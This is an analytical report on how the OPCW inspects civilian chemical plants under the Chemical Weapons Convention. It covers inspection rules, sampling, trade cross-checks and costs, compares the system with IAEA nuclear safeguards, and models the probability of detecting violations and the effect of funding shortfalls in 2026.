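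| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | No Schedule 1 chemical is present; declared quantities are right; nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to a forbidden purpose | Normal, unless both sides agree to do without |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Activities match the declaration; no Schedule 1 chemical is present | Only if the government asks |
| OCPF | 120 hours | 24 hours | Activities match the declaration; no Schedule 1 chemical is present | Only if the government asks |

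The limits for Schedule 1 chemicals depend on the type of facility. Each country may have one "single small-scale facility" for making them, where inspectors mainly check that the total stays below one tonne. The Chemical Weapons Convention also prohibits reaction vessels larger than 100 litres at that facility. The OPCW may install monitoring instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, but it has no general right to do so at an OCPF.

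Inspectors do not have to show that nobody has diverted chemicals from a Schedule 3 site, although the British guide says they draw up a mass balance there as well.

A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and a government about one site. It covers how often inspectors will come, how intensively they will work and what procedures they will follow. When a government first declares an inspectable Schedule 2 site, the OPCW should make its initial inspection within a year. Inspectors draft the agreement during that visit, and the two sides then have 90 days to conclude it.

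Later teams can therefore start work on terms everyone already knows. An OCPF team usually has no such agreement. If something puzzles the inspectors and they want to see a building outside the declared plants, they have to negotiate access during the 24 hours allowed for the inspection. The average OCPF inspection in 2024 took less than half as many inspector-days as the average Schedule 2 inspection.

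### Managed access

The pesticide company might not want foreign chemists to see its catalyst or the temperature settings on a control panel. Managed access lets it protect such secrets. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. The government can also limit sample analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the analysis doesn't have to reveal the rest of the recipe. If there are many sensitive buildings, inspectors may be allowed into only a certain number, but they can choose which ones.

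A government that limits access must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden object has nothing to do with weapons. Staff might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At the pesticide site, they could cover the control panel but let the inspectors follow the pipes from the feed tanks to the reactor and then to storage.

The American handbook suggests some less obvious methods, such as planning a route that avoids sensitive areas or leaving equipment uncovered so that nobody notices it. It also warns that officials will not treat information as confidential unless the company has identified it as such. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because inspectors may become suspicious if a site uses it routinely.

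Inspectors have the weakest access rights at OCPFs, which are also the sites they know least about. At an OCPF, the government may manage access even to the plants the inspectors have come to see. At a Schedule 2 site, it may manage access only to areas outside the declared plants, and only if there is no facility agreement.

### Sampling

A chemical trace can reveal production missing from the records. Inspectors may take samples at an OCPF to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Site staff normally draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the site can keep a duplicate. Where possible, the inspectors analyse the sample on site with their own equipment, which usually adds two people to the team and requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space. If doubt remains, the inspectors can send a sample from an OCPF to outside laboratories, but only with the government's consent.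 At least two laboratories must then analyse it.

The treaty is stricter about Schedule 2 sites, where sampling "shall" take place, but in practice sampling is rare. Inspectors took samples on 11 of their 241 industry inspections in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and six of 200 in 2024. One of those six was at a British OCPF, so at least 37 of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections in 2024 involved no sampling. At nearly all sites, inspectors therefore rely on what they see, what they read and what people tell them to conclude that no Schedule 1 chemical is present.

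### Findings and follow-up

Inspectors have 24 hours after the inspection to write up their preliminary findings and discuss them with the company and its government. The OPCW's form for OCPFs has one column for what the government declared and another for what the inspectors verified. The team leader signs the document, and a government representative countersigns to acknowledge it. Before the team leaves a British site, officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any papers without permission.

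The inspectors must finish a factual report within 10 days. The government can comment on it, and the report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The OPCW sorts any problems by how serious they are rather than giving a pass or fail grade.

| Result | What it means | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to provide further information | The declaration has minor errors, which the government should correct next time | 108 |
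| Issue requiring further attention | The declaration has a serious error or omission, such as an undeclared plant, and the government needs to take action | 11 |
| Uncertainty | Inspectors could not confirm compliance because they lacked records or access | 0 |

The Director-General would ask the government to explain any uncertainty and, if that did not settle the question, would have to inform the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the OPCW's work. In Britain, a company that failed to keep proper records or blocked the inspectors could also face prosecution.

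Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024, which means they got enough access and information to complete their checks at all 200 sites. This is stronger evidence of compliance the more likely such checks are to detect a violation. The 11 more serious issues may have been concentrated in a small part of the industry, since the UK government says such issues usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. Inspectors visited only 52 of those sites in 2024, so if all 11 issues arose there, they affected about one in five.

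The minor errors can affect which sites are inspected. More than half of the inspections led to a recommendation to improve the declaration. Some of these mistakes are harmless, such as an outdated company name. But the British guide's list of common errors also includes the number of plants, the number of PSF plants, the product codes and the output range, which are used to calculate the A15 score. If the owner of a site that makes 1,050 tonnes a year reported 950, the site would move to a lower output range and its score would fall by two thirds. The three OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable in 2024 were in the lottery only because of such errors. An inspection corrects the entry for only one site, and inspectors visit only about 3 percent of OCPFs a year.

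### Cross-checking trade

The OPCW can also check some declarations without leaving its offices. Each government declares how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical its country imported from and exported to each other country. If one country declares that it exported 100 tonnes to a neighbour, the neighbour should declare 100 tonnes of imports. If the neighbour declares only 60, somebody may have diverted the other 40.

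According to the OPCW, declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between member states. The quantities were above the declaration threshold in 807 cases, and the figures did not match in 567 of those, or 70 percent. The mismatches involved 89 states.

Many innocent causes are possible. The simplest is that one side never filed a declaration. According to the 2023 figures, 124 states traded in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states submitted declarations for that year. The OPCW therefore had no declarations from at least 22 trading states to compare with their partners' figures.

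Timing and routing can also cause mismatches. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and the importer will probably report the cargo in different years. If the ship stops at a port in a third country, they may report different origins or destinations.

Governments may also count the same trade differently. The treaty generally exempts mixtures that contain only a little of a scheduled chemical, so one government might include a solution that another leaves out. One might report the weight of the whole solution and the other only the weight of the chemical in it. Britain collects data on Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals however small the amount, so its total would be higher than that of a trading partner that ignored small shipments.

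With so many mismatches, the OPCW can learn little from any one of them. Suppose every diversion caused a mismatch. Because about 70 percent of honest transfers also cause one, finding a mismatch would multiply the odds of diversion by only about 1.4. If better reporting cut that share to 5 percent, finding a mismatch would multiply the odds by 20. The size of the gap helps somewhat in judging a mismatch, since a difference of 40 tonnes is more worrying than one of 40 kilograms. The OPCW works with governments to resolve the discrepancies, and member states discussed the problem again in 2024. Even perfect trade data would not help with the pesticide site's unlisted products, because governments do not have to declare trade in them.

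## Counting inspector-days and cost against nuclear safeguards

The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, about as many days as ten full-time employees work in a year. The table shows how many of those days went to each class of site, using figures from the OPCW's report for 2024. The last column divides the days for each class by the number of inspectable sites in it, including uninspected ones.

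| Class | Inspectable sites | Inspections | Share of sites visited | Inspector-days | Days per inspection | Days per inspectable site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 229 | 20.8 | 8.2 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 755 | 18.0 | 3.3 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 98 | 9.8 | 0.26 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 1,141 | 8.3 | 0.26 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 2,223 | 11.1 | 0.44 |

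OCPFs make up 88 percent of the sites but took 51 percent of the inspector-days. Schedule 2 sites took 34 percent, though they make up less than 5 percent of the sites. Inspectors visit a Schedule 2 site about six times as often as an OCPF and use a little over twice as many inspector-days per visit, so the average Schedule 2 site gets about 13 times as many inspector-days as the average OCPF.

The pattern was similar in 2025. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors again made 200 visits, in 39 countries: 11 to Schedule 1 facilities, 49 to Schedule 2 sites, 10 to Schedule 3 sites and 130 to OCPFs.

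### The average gap between visits

At the 2024 rate of 137 OCPF inspections a year, inspectors would need about 32 years to make as many visits as there are inspectable OCPFs (4,441). The same calculation gives 37 years for Schedule 3 sites, 5.5 years for Schedule 2 and 2.5 years for Schedule 1.

The 32-year figure is an average, and few plants will have intervals close to it, partly because of chance. If every OCPF had the same 3.1 percent chance of a visit each year, 27 percent would have had at least one visit after ten years, and 36 percent would have had none after 32 years.

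The lottery also favours high-relevance plants. In the 2022 selection, they made up 22 percent of all plants and were about 2.4 times as likely as the others to be visited. If both figures were the same in 2024, the average gap between visits was about 18 years for a high-relevance plant and 42 years for any other.

A plant's location matters at least as much, because the treaty caps the number of visits to each country. In the country with the most unvisited plants, a plant might open, run for decades and close without an inspection.

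An average gap also does not show how many plants inspectors have already seen, which in most countries is nearly all of them. Someone judging an inspection plan would therefore learn more from selection probabilities broken down by country and by relevance than from the overall average.

### The number of inspections a year

Coverage also depends on how many visits the member states pay for, and the OPCW still makes fewer than it did before the pandemic.

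| Year | Industry inspections |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 241 each year |
| 2020 | 82 |
| 2021 | 80 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 (approved) |
| 2027 | 241 (approved) |

From 2020 to 2025, the OPCW made 528 fewer visits than it would have made at the old rate, or more than two years' worth. If it reaches 241 visits in 2027 and divides them among the classes of facility as it did in 2024, about 165 will go to OCPFs, and the average gap between visits to an OCPF will fall from 32 years to 27.

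Member states argued over the number of inspections while negotiating the 2026–2027 budget. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the annual conference of member states, urged the OPCW to ensure that the 241 inspections take place. India had already told the Executive Council, in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, that 241 restored the earlier level and was not an increase. It suggested paying for the inspections from a 2024 surplus if money ran short. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* welcomed the higher number. China, the second-largest contributor, listed the number of industry inspections among its remaining concerns in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言* without saying whether it wanted more or fewer, but it agreed not to block the budget.

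In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not carry out all 210 visits approved for that year. He cited worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions on the OPCW's operations in several countries.

### What an inspection costs

The OPCW's budget allows a rough estimate of the cost per inspection, which it does not state directly. For 2026 the OPCW (2025) approved total spending of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. Dividing the verification budget by the 210 planned industry inspections gives about €158,000 each.

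That figure is too high, because the same money pays for other work, including visits related to old and abandoned weapons. One way to separate the two is by inspector-days. In 2024 weapons-related work took 1,307 inspector-days, of which 820 went to non-routine missions. The estimate needs three assumptions:

- Weapons-related work takes 1,307 inspector-days again in 2026.
- An industry inspection takes 11.1 inspector-days on average, as it did in 2024, so 210 of them take about 2,330.
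- Every inspector-day uses an equal share of the verification budget.

The total is then about 3,640 inspector-days at €9,100 each. Industry inspections account for €21.3 million of the budget, or about €101,000 per inspection. An OCPF inspection costs about €76,000 on average, and a Schedule 2 inspection about €164,000.

The €9,100 for each inspector-day has to cover travel, equipment, work on declarations at headquarters, and inspectors' preparation and training time, as well as wages. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW's inspectors spent 984 days on courses. At that pace they would spend about 2,400 days a year in training, slightly more than they spend inspecting industry.

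The 2027 budget suggests a much lower cost for each additional inspection, about €31,000. It provides for 31 more industry inspections than in 2026 but only €963,000 more for verification.

| Method | Money counted | Inspections | Cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the whole verification budget to industry inspections | €33.2 million | 210 | €158,000 |
| Divide the verification budget by inspector-days | €21.3 million | 210 | €101,000 |
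| Count only the increase from 2026 to 2027 | €0.96 million | 31 | €31,000 |

The lowest figure is the least reliable, because salaries may rise between the two years and the OPCW may be planning to spend less on some other part of verification. Still, an extra visit plausibly costs far less than the average one, since the OPCW already employs the inspectors and owns the equipment. The average is a better guide for planning a new inspectorate, which would first have to hire inspectors and buy equipment.

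None of the three estimates includes a share of the €47.5 million that the OPCW budgeted for administration, international cooperation and other costs in 2026. They also leave out what governments spend on escorts and what companies spend on preparing for a visit.

### Several sites on one trip

The OPCW saves money by inspecting more than one site on the same trip, which it calls a sequential inspection. Suppose a team of three needs three days at each of two plants, plus a day to fly each way. Two separate trips take ten days. If the plants are close enough for the team to drive from one to the other in the evening, a single trip takes eight. The OPCW saves six days of staff time (two for each inspector) and three return flights.

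In 2024 the OPCW made 54 sequential trips, to 34 countries. On 42 of them the team stayed in one country, and on the other 12 it crossed a border between sites. The total included 13 "long industry missions" to ten countries. If every sequential trip had covered just two sites, the OPCW would have needed 146 trips for its 200 inspections, 27 percent fewer than if it had made a separate trip for each. Any trip that covered three or more sites would have reduced the number further.

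The OPCW probably has limited room to save more by combining visits. In 2019 it made 60 sequential trips and carried out 241 inspections, so it was already combining visits slightly more often in 2024 than before the pandemic. The lottery also spreads visits widely. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries, an average of about five per country, and not all of those five would have been close together or due at the same time of year.

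### Unpaid contributions in 2026

Member states are supposed to pay their contributions within 30 days of receiving the bill, but many do not. When the OPCW adopted its budget in November 2025, 32 states were in arrears. Late payments that year had forced it to take €3.0 million from its Working Capital Fund, a reserve that member states aim to keep at €8 million to €9 million.

The shortfall in 2026 is far larger. On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, Reuters, 2026) attributed this largely to the United States, the biggest contributor, which had not paid its full share for the year. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had reported that the United States had halted funding for finding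 and destroying chemical weapons. *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (Sputnik, 2026) put the unpaid contributions at about €20 million. That is more than twice the reserve fund's target and about 60 percent of the verification budget.

Dallafior ordered all branches of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while they took stock and reviewed the plans for 2027. Press accounts differ on when a longer stoppage might begin. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) quotes her as saying that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the arrears were paid very soon. Sputnik reports the same remark with a date of 1 December. Kommersant's date fits her order better, since the December pause was already settled.

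It is not yet clear how many industry inspections the OPCW will lose, but earlier rates allow a rough estimate. It carried out 46 between the Executive Council's session in October 2025 and the end of that year, or about 15 a month. At that rate, if the pause covers all industry visits, it could remove around 15 of the 210 planned for 2026. The loss could be greater if the pause continued into the new year, because inspectors made 45 visits between the start of 2026 and 10 March, or about 20 a month.

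Cancelling inspections would not save much money. At €31,000 each, cancelling 15 would save less than €0.5 million, and cancelling a whole year's 210 would save only about €6.5 million. Most of an inspectorate's costs are fixed, at least in the short run, so a funding crisis can stop inspections even though the savings fall far short of covering the deficit. An inspectorate that depends on one country for much of its income is vulnerable to such a crisis, whatever inspection method it uses.

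### The IAEA's workload

The IAEA publishes inspection totals each year in its Safeguards Statement. In the early 2020s, it applied safeguards at about 1,300 locations and carried out about 2,100 inspections a year. Its staff spent about 13,500 days a year in the field, and its regular budget for safeguards was around €150 million. These rounded figures are precise enough to compare the scale of the two systems, but not to track changes from year to year.

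The table compares them with the OPCW's inspections in 2024 and the estimated €21.3 million it budgeted for industry inspections in 2026. The OPCW's cost per inspection is that amount divided by the 210 visits in the same budget.

| Measure | OPCW industry inspections | IAEA safeguards (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5,072 | 1,300 |
| Inspections a year | 200 | 2,100 |
| Days in the field | 2,223 | 13,500 |
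| Annual cost | €21 million | €150 million |
| Inspections per site | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| Field days per site | 0.44 | 10 |
| Field days per inspection | 11 | 6 |
| Cost per site | €4,200 | €115,000 |
| Cost per inspection | €101,000 | €71,000 |
| Cost per field day | €9,100 | €11,000 |

The average site under IAEA safeguards gets about 40 times as many inspections as the average chemical site, 24 times as many field days and 27 times as much spending. But the two organisations spend similar amounts per field day, and a single OPCW inspection takes more days than an IAEA one. Nuclear safeguards are more intensive mainly because inspectors visit each site more often.

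### Differences in how the two bodies count

Part of the gap arises because the two agencies count days differently. The IAEA includes travel and rest days in its field days. The OPCW seems to leave most travel out of its inspector-days, since an average of 8.3 at an OCPF gives each member of a three-person team less than three days for the briefing, the inspection and the preliminary findings. If the OPCW added two travel days for each of three inspectors on all 200 visits, its total would rise to about 3,400 days, or 0.67 per site. The IAEA would then spend about 15 times as many days per site as the OPCW, instead of 24 times as many.

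The two bodies also count visits differently. The IAEA separately counts visits to check a facility's design and the short-notice visits it calls complementary access. Including these brings its total to about 3,000 visits a year, raises the average to 2.3 per location, and lowers the field days per visit to between four and five.

The IAEA's 1,300 locations also vary widely, from power reactors and enrichment plants to hundreds of places such as universities and hospitals that hold small amounts of nuclear material and need little attention. The average for all locations therefore understates the effort at the sites that matter most. The thousands of OCPFs lower the OPCW's average in the same way. Schedule 1 facilities get 8.2 inspector-days per site, not far below the IAEA's average of 10, although the OPCW's figure covers only 28 sites.

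The budgets also differ somewhat in what they cover. The IAEA's safeguards money pays for cameras, seals, laboratory analysis and the study of satellite images as well as inspectors. Governments make voluntary contributions on top of the regular budget. The costs per site are therefore useful for judging orders of magnitude, but a difference of 20 or 30 percent between the two bodies would mean little.

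### Differences that come from the task

The rest of the gap comes mainly from what each inspectorate has to find out. The IAEA has a one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium, which even yearly visits can't meet, so its inspectors have to keep returning to measure what a plant holds. The OPCW has no such deadline at an OCPF and no material balance to close.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement shows how much routine inspection governments were prepared to accept for these purposes. It sets a ceiling for each type of facility, in days on which one inspector has access to the site for up to eight hours:

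| Type of facility | Maximum routine inspection a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant, with uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent | 100 person-days, plus 0.4 for each "effective kilogram" |
| Other plant, with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium | 30 times the square root of the number of effective kilograms, with a ceiling of at least 450 person-days |

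Effective kilograms give more weight to material closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the agreement multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. An enrichment plant that ships 50 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent would have 50,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 80 effective kilograms, so its ceiling would be 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 132 person-days a year. Counting the plant's depleted uranium would add a few more person-days.

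The IAEA's allowance of 132 person-days at the enrichment plant, which it does not have to use in full, is about 500 times the 0.26 inspector-days that the OPCW spends per inspectable OCPF. The treaties account for only a small part of this difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to two visits a year to the same OCPF, or about 17 inspector-days at the average visit length in 2024, and the ceiling at the enrichment plant is only about eight times as high.

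The difference is much larger in practice because of the number of chemical plants. To inspect every OCPF once a year, the OPCW would need about 37,000 inspector-days, nearly three times the IAEA's worldwide total. These inspections would cost about €138 million a year at the estimated €31,000 per extra visit. At the average of €76,000 per visit, they would cost almost €340 million, four times the OPCW's entire budget. Governments would also have to lift the cap on visits to each country.

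## Estimating the chance of catching a violation at a declared plant

Visiting every OCPF once a year would cost more than the OPCW's whole budget, so member states have accepted a much lower inspection rate. The assurance this provides depends on two probabilities. The selection probability, p, is the chance that inspectors visit a given plant in a given year. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a visit finds a violation if there is one.

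### The chance over several years

To catch a violating plant in a particular year, inspectors have to visit it and also find the violation, which has a probability of p × d. They miss it with a probability of 1 − pd. If each year is independent of the others, they miss it for T years in a row with a probability of (1 − pd)^T. Therefore:

Chance of detection within T years = 1 − (1 − pd)^T

In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of 4,441 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), so p, the chance that a plant is visited in a given year, was 0.031. If d, the chance that a visit detects a violation, is 0.5, then pd is 0.0154, and the chance of detection within five years is 1 − 0.9846^5, or about 7.5 percent. The five-year chance is 38 percent at Schedule 2 sites, where inspectors made 42 visits among 229 sites, and 97 percent at a plant visited every year.

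The value of 0.5 for d is an assumption. To measure d, the OPCW would have to send inspectors to plants with known violations, perhaps mock ones set up for an exercise, and count how many they found. d would also vary with the type of violation. Inspectors are more likely to notice nerve agent production in the main reactor hall than a small batch in a building they never ask to see. The table therefore gives the chance of catching a violation within five years for three values of d.

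| Type of site | Selection probability | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCPF | 3.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 13% |
| Schedule 2 | 18% | 8.8% | 38% | 59% |
| Any site with a yearly visit | 100% | 41% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Even perfect inspections would catch only 14.5 percent of violating "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) within five years, because inspectors would not visit the other 85.5 percent. Within that limit, doubling d, the chance that an inspection detects a violation, helps about as much as doubling the number of visits. It may also be cheaper, since inspectors can, for example, take samples without making a separate trip.

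Inspectors could also raise d by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but this would cause more false alarms. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) uses the probabilities of both errors, false alarms and missed violations, to work out an inspector's best test. Suppose one OCPF in a thousand is violating the treaty and inspectors wrongly accuse 1 percent of honest plants. In 137 visits they could expect 1.4 false alarms and 0.07 true detections, a ratio of about 20 to 1. An organisation that depends on governments' goodwill would probably want stronger evidence before accusing anyone, which keeps d down.

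### Where the formula fails

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) uses the term "inspection game" for a situation in which the inspected party breaks the rules on purpose and plans around the inspector. A factory that tests light bulbs, by contrast, can treat faults as random.

A government that wanted to misuse a civilian plant could start by choosing one that inspectors are unlikely to visit. By April 2015 inspectors had visited about 1,400 of the 4,417 declared OCPFs, according to the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board. That left roughly 1,000 unvisited plants in each of the lottery's three pools. The OPCW planned about 115 visits to pool A that year and 7 to pool C, so the average plant's chance of a visit was over 11 percent in A and 0.7 percent in C. If those rates held for five years and d was 0.5, the chance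 of detection would be about a quarter in pool A and under 2 percent in pool C. Pool C plants should be harder to misuse, which is why the lottery rarely selects them, but a patient violator might accept the extra work.

A visit is also usually followed by a long gap, whereas the formula assumes that a visit this year has no effect on the chance of one next year. The OPCW planned 27 repeat visits to OCPFs for 2021. Unless many of the 1,400 plants had closed, the average chance of a repeat visit was at most 1.9 percent, which gives a five-year chance of detection of under 5 percent. The chance is lower still for a plant that inspectors left last month, because the 2019 changes to the lottery made quick returns rarer. Regular visits are even easier to plan around. If inspectors came to a Schedule 2 site exactly every five and a half years, an owner who began a violation just after they left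 could continue for five years with no risk of being caught by them, although the formula gives a 38 percent chance of detection.

Inspectors may also miss the same violation repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose half of violators hide their work so well that no routine visit would reveal it, while any visit would expose the other half. The average d is still 0.5, and the five-year chance of detection at OCPFs barely changes, at 7.3 percent. The chance falls from 38 to 32 percent at Schedule 2 sites, and from 97 to 50 percent with yearly visits, where further visits would not raise it. An inspectorate that already visits often may therefore gain more from changing its methods between visits than from adding visits.

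The five days' notice before an OCPF inspection gives a violator time to clean up, which should lower d. A recent case in Syria, though not a routine industry inspection, shows how evidence can be lost before a visit. In January 2026 the OPCW sent a team to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. It had been planning the visit with the Syrian authorities since August 2025 and had advised them to leave the cylinders in place. When the team arrived, officials said the cylinders were gone. They later explained that somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria opened an investigation, and the explanation may be innocent, but inspectors could no longer examine the cylinders intact.

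Finally, the formula assumes that a violation continues until inspectors find it. Suppose instead that a plant makes nerve agent for two months and that detectable traces remain for another three. The chance that inspectors visit during those five months and find the evidence is 0.031 × 5/12 × 0.5, or 0.6 percent, and later visits don't raise it. Even a yearly visit on a random date would have only a 21 percent chance of catching this violation.

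### One violator or many

An inspectorate may be more likely to discover a large programme that uses many plants in one country. Suppose a state has 300 OCPFs, ten of which are being used to violate the treaty, and inspectors visit nine different plants in a year, about as many as the average inspection rate would give.

The first visit misses all ten violators with probability 290/300. If it does, the second misses them with probability 289/299, because one fewer honest plant remains in the pool, and so on down to 282/292 for the ninth. Multiplying the nine fractions gives 0.73, so the chance of visiting at least one violator is about 27 percent. This calculation assumes sampling without replacement, with every plant equally likely to be selected. The next table varies the number of violators and adds a column for 18 visits, the most the treaty would allow in such a state.

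| Violating plants among 300 | Chance of visiting at least one in 9 visits | In 18 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 27% | 47% |
| 30 | 62% | 86% |

These are the chances of visiting a violator, but inspectors must also notice the violation. With d at 0.5, nine visits have a 14 percent chance of exposing at least one of the ten violators. If all ten plants kept violating for five years and inspectors randomly selected plants anew each year, the chance would rise to 53 percent, compared with about 7 percent for a single violator in the same state.

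The preference for unvisited plants slightly helps inspectors here, although it also helps a violator who has just had an inspection. Five separate draws of nine plants would have a 79 percent chance of reaching at least one violator. If inspectors never returned to the same plant, they would cover 45 different plants and the chance would be 81 percent.

Finding one violator may also not be enough to reveal a national programme. In a single year, nine visits have only about a 3 percent chance of reaching two or more of the ten plants. Without further inspections, inspectors who found a violation could therefore mistake it for the work of one rogue company.

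### Quantity and time goals at the IAEA

The IAEA works in the opposite direction, starting with a significant quantity and a deadline, then planning enough inspection to detect a diversion of that size in time. Under its traditional safeguards criteria, the quantity goal at a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period. The timeliness goal covers sudden removals and requires checks during the year.

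The timing depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For individual states, planners can also set a target probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time.

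Avenhaus and Krieger work through an example from European stores for used reactor fuel. Each sealed cask holds 19 fuel elements, and a single element contains about 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is one significant quantity. A violator would need to open only one cask, so inspectors must be able to detect one broken seal. In a store with 100 casks, they have to check 50 seals for a 50 percent chance of finding it.

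The example also compares frequent visits with thorough ones. A full stocktake at the end of the year would reveal any loss, and inspectors can make surprise visits at three points before then. To keep the expected delay before detection to six months, even if the violator times the theft as well as possible, they could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits or 46 on each of three. One visit needs the fewest checks in total, but at five minutes a seal, those checks would take seven hours.

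An equivalent target for OCPFs would be expensive to meet. If member states wanted a 50 percent chance of catching a violating plant within five years, and d were 0.5, the annual selection probability would have to be 26 percent. That means about 1,150 visits a year, more than eight times as many as in 2024.

The CWC sets no such target for OCPFs, partly because there is no obvious quantity to choose. The amount of nerve agent that matters ranges from the tonnes an army might need to the very small amount needed for a murder. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin. The OPCW's Director-General responded that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon under the treaty. A target quantity large enough for inspectors to work with would therefore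 exclude many violations.

Even if governments agreed on a quantity, inspectors could not use material accountancy to look for it at an OCPF. There is also no standard conversion time. A plant that already makes phosphorus compounds might need few changes to make nerve agent, while a soap factory might need new equipment. The treaty instead sets the goal of finding no Schedule 1 chemicals at all, but it does not state how likely inspectors must be to find one that is present, or how soon.

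### Whether low odds deter

A small chance of detection can deter a violation if the penalty is large. Suppose a violator gains G if undetected and loses L if caught. Violating is a bad bet when the chance of detection multiplied by L exceeds the chance of escape multiplied by G. With a 7.5 percent chance of detection over five years, L has to be more than 12 times G. At Schedule 2 sites, L has to be more than 1.6 times G, and with yearly visits, only about a thirtieth of G. If d at an OCPF were only 0.1, L would have to be more than 64 times G.

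For many governments, a penalty of 12 times the gain may be realistic. A state with large export industries could lose far more from sanctions than it would gain from a secret batch of nerve agent. A chemical company would risk its business, and prison for its managers, to serve a customer it could probably do without.

A violator also risks exposure by the operators, engineers, suppliers and drivers that a production line needs. If 50 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so within five years would be 92 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest why inspections may add only a little to the existing risk. A government could also avoid being selected for inspection by using a secret military site. If that is cheaper or safer than misusing a commercial plant, inspections at declared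 plants only have to add enough risk to keep the secret site the better option.

Game theory supports random inspections under certain conditions. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. In this model, if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. The OPCW makes a similar commitment by publishing its lottery rules. But a state that has had its maximum of 20 visits by October knows that its OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites will get no more routine visits that year. If the pause in OPCW operations from 1 December 2026 covers all industry inspections, every state would likewise know that no more routine visits are coming that year.

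In the model by Avenhaus and Krieger, an operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, and obeys the rules if the penalty exceeds the gain expected before detection. With only a year-end stocktake, a violation could go undetected for up to 12 months. One surprise visit that never misses a violation reduces the expected delay to 5.5 months, and two reduce it to 4. A penalty less than half as large can then still deter violations. This result depends on the stocktake, which is certain to reveal any violation by the end of the year. OCPFs have no equivalent, and at the 2024 inspection rate with d at 0.5, a continuing violation would go undetected for about 65 years on average.

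A low chance of detection is least reliable as a deterrent when the violator is a government. A government employs the officials who escort the inspectors, can punish witnesses, and is unlikely to prosecute itself. It may also doubt that other governments would penalize it. Inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in November 2018, and the OPCW had still not resolved the matter after another round of inspections there six years later. Syria's civil war and its alliance with Russia make it an unusual case, but a state with powerful allies might expect similar treatment. A state that planned to use its weapons soon would have even less reason to worry about an inspection years later.

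The same selection probability therefore deters some states and not others. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute at the IAEA over whether one overall detection probability could work for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The OPCW has the same difficulty because the A15 score measures what a plant could make but not what its government might gain from a violation.

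### The Scientific Advisory Board's criticism

In its 2015 report, the working group doubted that more visits would solve the problem. A routine inspection checks only a small part of what a state has promised, and the group questioned "the real value of the current frequency of on-site inspections" as overall assurance of compliance. The OPCW was then making 241 industry inspections a year.

As a supplement, the group proposed visits to national authorities, which could develop into formal audits of how those authorities collect data. States that volunteered would get fewer inspections in return, particularly at OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites. The lottery could allow for this without a treaty change, because it already takes account of information the OPCW holds about each plant.

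Audits would probably correct many of the errors that affect the lottery, because one audit could find a mistake in a government's method that affects hundreds of entries. Audits would also help against a company that deceives its own government. But they would be a poor replacement for visits if the government were the violator, because the officials who prepared the false declaration would also answer the auditors' questions. That government would also have a good reason to keep its paperwork in order and earn the reduction.

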